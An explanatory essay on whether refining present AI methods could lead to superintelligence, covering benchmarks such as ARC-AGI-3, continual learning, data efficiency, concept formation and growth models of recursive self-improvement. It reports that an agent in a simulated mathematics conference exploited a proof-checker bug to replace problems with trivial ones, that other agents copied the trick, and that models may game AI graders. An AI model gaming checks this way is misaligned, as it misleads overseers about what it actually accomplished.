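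Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of them had the highest scores on its index. Zvi, in *AI #197*, similarly found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways.

So the second premise holds for tests but only partly for work. A model that falls short of an employee may still improve quickly, but nobody can safely use test scores to predict when AI will reach human level.

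### Past the human level

Genewein and colleagues see no good reason for AI to stop at the human level. A computer can run faster when better chips arrive, hold far more in its working memory, and copy a trained system with everything it has learned. Human brains can't do any of this, so more compute increases these advantages. But an AI system might not have better ideas than the best scientists, since it could be faster and know more while still thinking along familiar lines.

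They also offer a theoretical argument based on AIXI, an ideal agent that one of them, Marcus Hutter, defined mathematically. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives simpler ones more weight. A hypothesis that takes a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict its observations well, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

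No computer can run AIXI, but a network that learns to predict an enormous variety of data may approximate its prediction component, and planning could supply the rest. On this view, present methods might approach the upper limit of intelligence without meeting any barrier in principle. Genewein and colleagues call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. Its main weakness is that the simplest programs that approximate AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for small improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* goes further and rejects the comparison between language models and this kind of ideal prediction.

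### Many copies of a human-level system

A less theoretical route is to run a great many fast copies of a system that is no smarter than a human expert. Together they might outperform any human organisation, just as a research institute solves problems that no single member could.

There may be no shortage of copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in the near future, if they run on cheap models. Those models are well below expert level, however, so the estimate is better evidence of how many agents there could be than of how good the organisation would be.

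Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that N copies each estimate something and take the average, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average is then only as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent ones. The loss is much smaller when the copies can test their answers, because a program that crashes reveals the error whoever wrote it. Developers can also give copies different training, information and tools. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of nearly identical language models can gain from working together.

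Coordination also limits how much extra workers can speed up a project. If 5 percent of the work consists of steps that must follow one another, adding workers can never make the project more than 20 times as fast. An organisation of 20,000 human experts would already be very close to that limit, and a million AI copies working at human speed would barely improve on it. Copies that think ten times as fast could also shorten the sequential steps, and so finish in a tenth of the time. On projects like this, faster thinking helps far more than additional copies, though it doesn't shorten steps that depend on a slow experiment.

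AI systems would have some advantages in organising themselves. They can exchange information much faster than people, and Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could in effect talk to every employee and would need few layers of management. But mistaken beliefs could also spread very quickly through such a group. They write that present groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that specialisation is often superficial.

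The most impressive recent example comes from Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that, according to the company, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and built a working prototype of an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. If the company's account is accurate, this is evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large project with many parts that have to fit together. It is weaker evidence that they could make a discovery, because people have already written many operating systems and the agents could check quickly whether theirs worked.

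### Chess and Go

Programmers have already taken AI past the best humans in two famous games, and the two cases point in different directions.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so four moves, two by each side, lead to about 1.5 million positions. As Genewein and colleagues note, brute force alone fails even in chess. Over several decades, programmers made the search more selective. For example, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes it worse than another move already considered. In the ideal case, this lets the program look twice as far ahead with the same work. Engineers also built faster hardware and improved the scoring. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed, added more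 chess knowledge and won the rematch in 1997.

Deep Blue still searched and scored positions, as chess programs had since the 1950s. Later programs kept improving, and passing the human level required no special change in method. Refining an existing method therefore clearly worked in chess, although chess is only one narrow task.

The same approach failed in Go. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so four moves lead to about 3.9 billion positions. Scoring them was even harder, because Go has no simple rule like counting the pieces, which in chess gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In the late 1990s, strong amateurs could beat the best programs even after giving them a large head start. From 2006, programs improved a lot by playing many partly random games from a position to see who usually won. But no program beat a top professional on equal terms until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo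 defeated Lee Sedol. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes AlphaGo as a new architecture that combined deep neural networks with tree search.

Deep Blue's methods would not have mastered Go, however much computers improved. But neural networks and tree search both existed before AlphaGo, so for AI as a whole it was a spin-off of existing ideas. Computer Go was stuck until it could draw on deep learning, which other researchers had developed mainly for images and speech. Such help from other fields is less likely if basic ideas become rare in all of them.

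Present AI has an advantage over the Go programs of 1997 because it already learns from data how to judge things. It is unclear whether it can learn to judge research as well as it judges Go positions, because finding out whether a new idea works takes much longer than finishing a game.

### Who expects present methods to be enough?

Few people claim to know that improving present methods will be enough. Even Genewein and colleagues, who describe several routes to superintelligence, say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue.

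Yudkowsky expected deep insights to drive AI when he debated Hanson in 2008, but he no longer seems to think more are necessarily required. According to If Anyone Builds It, the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, minor adjustments to current techniques might lead to superintelligence, or to AIs that build slightly smarter AIs until one is superintelligent. The site says further insights might be needed, but that researchers will probably find them if so, since far more people work on AI now than in 2012.

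Scott Alexander makes a more definite case for extrapolation in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more resources. In his view, language models still improve with more resources, so the leading companies have little reason to risk money on an alternative. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it stopped.

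This is a good reason to give the current trend a lot of weight in a forecast, but a weaker reason to think present methods will be enough, because companies would keep scaling even if those methods were only a year from their limit. The figure of a few months is also optimistic, because it depends on one of the existing proposals working. Go programmers had plenty of proposals in 1997 and still needed another 19 years. However, they were a small group with little money, and AI companies today could test a promising idea on an enormous scale almost at once.

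## What might present AI methods lack?

The Go programs of the 1990s were stuck because their methods couldn't learn to judge a position. Critics suspect that language models lack something just as important. They most often name the ability to learn on the job, to learn from little data, to work well where nobody can check the answer, and to form new concepts. A missing ability would prevent existing methods from leading to superintelligence only if refining them couldn't supply it and AI systems couldn't do good research without it.

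### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay fixed after release. The model can still learn from the text it is given, but it loses what it learned when that text is gone. A developer could keep training it on each day's work, but then it tends to forget older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error on the new examples, including weights that the older skills depend on.

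James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a partial remedy in 2017. Once a network has learned one task, their method adds a penalty to its error on the next:

total = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. The more the old task depends on a weight, the more strongly the method pulls it back toward its old value, so unimportant weights can still move freely. One network learned ten Atari video games in turn this way, though it didn't play them as well as ten separate networks did. The method only refines gradient descent, so continual learning may not need a new paradigm, but a career requires learning far more than ten video games.

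In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) recounts a dinner where a biologist said that their work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel objects that someone would have to build a training process for that lab's slides, then another for the next small task, and a job can contain a hundred such tasks a day. A new technician learns each of them from a colleague's explanation and a little practice.

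Patel also argues that AI companies would not pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet if models could soon learn such things by themselves. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company that wants to sell a spreadsheet assistant this year will train one even if it expects self-taught models in three years. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once for all copies of a model.

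Saved notes can fill part of the gap. According to Genewein and colleagues, some people use the term continual learning for any saved output that spares later effort, including software tools and proofs. Zvi similarly writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has figured out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. Notes work well for facts and procedures, but less well for the look of a macrophage, which even an expert may struggle to put into words.

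Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, reaching human level perhaps five to ten years after the first versions. He compares this to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers are still improving. He also cites Beren Millidge's suggestion that copies of a model could work in different jobs and regularly bring what they learn back to a shared model. Retraining of that kind would be a refinement of existing methods.

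A good test would be to put an ordinary model in the biologist's lab for six months and compare its errors each month with those of a new technician. The model would have to improve on slides unlike the ones in its notes, without getting worse at anything else.

### A million times as much data?

The technician also learns from very few examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.) Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, but that holds only for models trained on close to 200 trillion tokens, near the top of his range.

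The gap is much smaller if everything a person sees, hears and feels counts as data, which Patel estimates at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

| Human data | Tokens by adulthood | Tokens for the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| Language only | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| All senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
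| All senses, high estimate | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 |

In 2024, Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. By his account, children learn from more data than language models do, and the problem with the models is that text is too poor a source.

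Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the large amount of sensory data people take in can't be what makes them intelligent. Gwern makes a similar argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around, so it doesn't show that a child could become intelligent without any senses.

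Another objection is that evolution did most of the training before birth. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes (Patel's figure is 3 gigabytes). Leading models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in our genes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found a good learning procedure. He adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models need so much data for each further skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

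Larger models do learn more from each word, so one might hope to close the gap by building a brain-sized network. A scaling law from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* study of 2022 suggests that this won't work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the number of weights and the amount of data, and E is the unavoidable error. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the term for size is β/α times as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term completely. The developer could then cut the data until the data term had grown to fill the space, which reduces D by a factor of

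(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve. Even the smallest ratio in the table would shrink only from 100 to about 12.

However, the law describes models that developers trained in one particular way. Gwern proposes a very different strategy: training extremely large networks on small, diverse, carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large gradient descent steps. He suspects that such a network would do badly until late in training and then reach a solution that generalises as people do. This is still only a proposal, but if he is right, cheap trials that stop early would miss the effect. He calls his idea a major change of scaling paradigm, but it would keep neural networks and gradient descent, so it would probably count as refinement by the definition used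 here.

Gwern also considers whether children learn so efficiently because they choose what to look at and ask questions. In theory this could explain the whole gap. He doubts that it does, because what children choose doesn't look like especially good data.

A reply to Patel titled *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* argues that the gap measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining is enormously wasteful, but it happens once, and the finished model may then learn quickly from what it sees during a task. The speed of that later learning probably matters more for new research.

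The waste matters little for common office work either, because, as Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of uses. It matters more in a new field of science, where no one has produced trillions of tokens yet. AI companies hope to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve the problem. In his 2025 essay, Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. But people often build machines with abilities they lack themselves, such as calculators. His objection is strong only if AI research requires learning a great deal from a few experiments.

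Researchers could show that they had closed the gap by training a model from scratch on a human amount of language. The BabyLM competition limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer, and their models remain far weaker than models trained on trillions. An easier test would be to give a finished model one textbook and a few exercises in a field that its training didn't cover.

### ARC-AGI-3

The closest thing to that easier test is a set of video games. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced them in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a way to win. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The games require no language or outside facts, only basic ideas such as what an object is.

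The scoring rewards players who need few moves, so a program gains little by trying everything. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI system scored 0.50 percent. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both models scored below 0.50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on another.

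A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness then in use. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time using only a list of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting the oldest part of the record. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

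OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests compared the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
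|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two months.

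This is encouraging for the thesis, because the apparent inability to learn was partly a lack of memory, which engineers could largely fix by keeping and summarising text. The result also bears on the dispute about data. It shows that a model can need a vast amount of data in training and still learn a new game from less experience than a person. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than models.

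It is less clear how general this ability is. Companies could practise on the public games and similar ones. The scored games aren't public, so a model can't memorise them, but it might have learned how such games tend to work. Anthropic didn't explain Claude Opus 5's large gain, and The Decoder, a news site, considers specially prepared data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts from researchers about Astra.

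ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and says it meets the challenge posed by the test, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. They also end, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could keep learning for months.

By November, the test could no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7 percent. Many other models are still far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test, a set of static puzzles, but only 5.8 percent on the games.

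### Work without an answer key

A player of these games eventually learns whether it has won, but in much other work, such as choosing a research question, it may take years to find out whether an answer was good.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success and a model that occasionally succeeds. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the model has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and training can strengthen whatever worked. If the chance is one in a million, the model will almost certainly fail every time and learn nothing. Patel says companies need so many worked examples from human experts because the examples raise the chance of success enough for training to start.

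In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a second student, who also does well but practises for only 100 hours, to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme case of the first student, which would explain how a model can do so well on difficult tests and still fix one bug by creating a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

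Patel also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning might need a million times as much compute for a gain like that between successive GPT generations. Ord based this on a few published charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Scores have risen so quickly since then that the estimate looks too pessimistic, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

Developers can extend training to other tasks by having experts write marking guides and having an AI system grade the answers. But the model may learn to get high marks from the grader without doing the task well. Genewein and colleagues think progress could stall for lack of a fast and reliable way to measure general ability beyond the human level. They call this the evaluation problem.

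AI agents can cheat even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

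Reasoning training helped on most of the tests that Epoch AI examined, so existing methods transfer to some extent. To show that refining these methods could close the gap, a developer would have to train a model only on checkable tasks, then give it work in a field where it had no special training. Experts who didn't know which answers came from the model could judge the results. If the work were research, they would also have to wait to see which of the proposed projects succeeded.

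AI research may be one of the easier fields for AI. A better training method usually produces measurably better results, although choosing what to try first takes judgement. A model could therefore become useful for AI research long before it can write a good novel.

### The abstraction barrier

The most fundamental alleged gap is an inability to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by observing and testing the physical world, whereas language models learn them ready-made from human text. The models may become very good at recombining these concepts without being able to form new ones, in which case they would exceed us only in speed and memory. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because something has to experience the world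 and connect it to symbols.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no person from that time could have done it either. Getting from there to Einstein took more than two centuries, many scientists, and instruments and measurements that did not yet exist. A fairer comparison would let many copies of the model work for a long time with access to laboratories, and people have much weaker intuitions about what would happen in that case.

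Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a more modest version, in which a model would learn only what people knew in 1911 and researchers would see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces were already known in 1911, so the remaining step was large but not absurd. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model needs, and the model might be too weak.

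Chess provides a partial counterexample. By computation alone, a neural network formed concepts that were new and useful to experts. AlphaZero taught itself the game, so it couldn't inherit the ideas of human players. Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched its network for concepts that didn't appear in human play, and used positions that illustrated them to teach four top grandmasters, who became better at solving such positions. But AlphaZero had a complete description of the board and a clear result after every game, whereas scientists first have to decide what to measure.

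GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a small scale. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, it invented its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans, according to ARC Prize. This shows that a language model can build a compact description of an unfamiliar world, though this one used familiar concepts such as coordinates, lengths and rotation.

A system that could propose new concepts would still have to test them. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments could limit the pace of progress, because chemical reactions and biological processes don't speed up when the researcher thinks faster. They also suggest that, despite the barrier, many copies of a human-level system might still reach superintelligence. They think removing the barrier directly may require a paradigm shift towards learning by interaction.

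The barrier matters to the thesis mainly if a better basis for AI requires a concept as new as gravity once was. Attention, which began as an extension of existing translation programs, did not require a concept that new.

### Additions or a different basis?

The best-known people who say that present methods lack something disagree about how much would have to change.

Hassabis proposes the smallest change to present methods. Around the turn of 2026, he said AI companies should scale present systems as far as possible, because these would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary, in areas such as continual learning, memory and planning. Patel's view seems fairly close, since he expects AI companies to improve continual learning in stages.

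Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and thinks another age of research has begun. He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He later clarified that progress from scaling would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He has an idea of what it is but hasn't published it, so nobody else can judge whether it would add to existing methods or replace them.

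Yann LeCun wants a different basis for AI, though still within deep learning. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which are systems that predict what will happen next and what their own actions would change. His networks learn from video and similar data, and they predict an abstract summary of what follows instead of every pixel. The system can then plan by trying out actions in its model. This would be a new paradigm idea if it replaced text prediction as the foundation of AI, but an addition to existing methods if developers attached such a model to a language model.

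Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants AI to combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he also called for models of the world and some built-in knowledge. Developers have already added part of this to existing models. Marcus argued in 2025 that reasoning models which write and run computer code had vindicated him, because code is a symbolic system. By the definition used here, such a combination is a spin-off rather than a different basis for AI.

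Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, calls for the biggest change to present methods. In his 2025 *Foom & Doom* essays, he predicts that AGI will eventually come from a new learning algorithm closer to the human brain's, not from language models. He stresses that people invented language, science and technology without anyone else's texts to imitate. If he is right, improving language models won't produce superintelligence directly, though the models might still help someone find the new algorithm.

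Many other researchers doubt that scaling is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. In the survey, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote in ARC Prize (2025), a review of that year's results, that AGI still needed new ideas.

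The AAAI question was only about scaling, though the result is often quoted against the idea that present methods can lead to superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI from a language model with better memory and continual learning could well have answered "unlikely", because those additions go beyond scaling. The survey also came before most of the progress in reasoning models. It shows that few of these researchers believed in scaling alone, but not how many thought AI needs a new basis.

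## How would better AI widen the bottleneck of human intelligence?

Someone has to find whatever present methods lack, and so far people have done most of that work. Progress therefore depends on the number of able researchers and on how well and fast they think. This limit is the bottleneck of human intelligence. It widens whenever people or machines do more thinking.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

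His premises don't establish how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10 percent more capable, the second designs a third that is 5 percent more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21 percent more capable than the first.

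In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap by proposing that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. Both replies seem right, so Good's conclusion needs evidence about how much progress a given amount of research brings.

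Good also begins with a machine that is already superintelligent, whereas the thesis needs only AI that is skilled at research. In a remark quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination. If that still holds, AI will widen the bottleneck first for refining existing methods, and later or not at all for finding basic ideas.

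### From cheaper thinking to better machines

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the mechanism into two parts. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems.

Suppose a company's computers can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that is as good and as fast as a human one. The copies work 168 hours a week and people work about 40, so the copies do the work of about 42,000 people. If they find a method that halves the compute each copy needs, the company can run 20,000 copies without buying more chips or hiring anyone, and those copies do the work of about 84,000 people.

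The loop speeds up only if each halving needs less than twice as much research as the one before. If the next halving needs 1.5 times as much research as this one, the doubled workforce will finish it in three quarters of the time. If it needs three times as much, the same workforce will take one and a half times as long.

Loops like this are common in technology. Engineers use better chips to run better chip-design software, for example, and that hasn't caused an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that AI may be different because the product could do more of the work. A chip helps with a few steps of chip design, whereas AI systems could take over a growing share of the tasks in AI research.

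### The growth equation

Economists describe this with an equation based on one that Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of chip research described earlier, published in 1995:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, which for AI is how much a system can do with a given amount of compute, g is the growth rate of A, and L is the amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.6, it raises the growth rate by only about 52 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third.

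The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative effort produces r doublings of A.

If the human workforce L is fixed, growth in A slows as A rises. With β at 0.6, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before. If the workforce instead grows at a steady rate n, growth in A settles at r × n. For example, if the workforce grows 10 percent a year and r is 1.5, efficiency grows about 15 percent a year. The chip industry maintained Moore's law in roughly this way, and the rate falls when the industry runs out of people to hire.

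If AI systems do all the research, L is the compute they run on, c, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = c × A. The equation becomes

g = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now makes further progress harder but also doubles the research workforce. When r is below 1, the first effect is larger, and growth slows down even with AI researchers. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

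The table shows how many years ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) would take under each arrangement, assuming that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes about a year in every case.

| Who does the research | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human workforce | 344 | 122 | 47 |
| Human workforce that doubles every five years | 41 | 29 | 19 |
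| AI systems on a fixed amount of compute | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |

With r at 1.5, the first three doublings by AI researchers take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That is physically impossible, so the equation must stop being true at some point. But the loop could still bring enormous gains before then.

The left column matters more for the thesis. With r at 0.75, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. Even so, AI researchers make as much progress in 20 years as a fixed human workforce would make in more than three centuries. In reality, their compute would grow too. If it grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as compute, which is three times as fast for an r of 0.75 and equally fast for an r of 0.5. Progress accelerates without more compute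 only if r is above 1, but a loop with a lower r can still widen the bottleneck a great deal.

Two technologies with the same r can also improve at very different speeds. Suppose r is still 1.5, but research is so hard to divide among many workers that λ is only 0.15 (and β is 0.1). The infinite series of doublings then takes 29 years instead of 7.7. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about this kind of delay. The delay would be shorter if AI systems improved mainly by thinking faster, since one researcher who works twice as fast doesn't need to coordinate with a second.

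### How large is r?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of a technology's efficiency by the growth of the research effort that produced it. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of computer chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gets 0.25 when it repeats the calculation.

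AI research is mostly software research, for which good records are rare. The best records Epoch AI found were for Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and researchers can convert that improvement into an equivalent gain in computing speed. The developers also record how many tests they run on proposed changes, which is a reasonable measure of effort. The estimate for r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 1.1.

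Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four central estimates were above 1, but none clearly so. Each rested on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published on the subject. Some also measured the wrong kind of efficiency. A vision program that needs less compute to train doesn't necessarily need less to run, so the gain might not allow more AI researchers to run.

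Forecasters have used these results to set ranges of r for AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research. In simulations the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They chose this range largely by judgement, and it allows for anything from a gradual slowdown to a very sharp acceleration.

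*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strong the loop is at present. It multiplies the strengths of the links within each loop, then adds the results. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in A lets researchers find improvements 0.5 percent faster because they can build on it, and another 0.4 percent faster because the AI systems that help them are more capable. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If better AI also leads to better chips, and that adds 0.2, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

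They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, they roughly estimate, each point has made it 9 percent more productive. They conclude that progress is not currently accelerating by itself, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. The 9 percent estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so the difference between 9 and 15 percent is less reliable than it looks.

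*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops outside software. Better software can speed up research in other fields, such as hardware, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The result shows that several weak loops can be strong together. It is poor evidence about dates because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the hard part.

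### When AI can do only part of the work

AI may learn to refine existing methods long before it can find new principles. Suppose a research team spends 90 percent of its time refining methods and 10 percent looking for new principles, and AI learns to do the refinement almost instantly.

If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the team can become at most ten times as fast, because a tenth of the work takes as long as before. The gain is smaller if AI is merely quick. Doing the refinement ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times. Thorstad takes a similar example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, in which engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's parts and the algorithm therefore becomes only ten times as fast. (Strictly, those parts have to account for nine tenths of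 its running time.)

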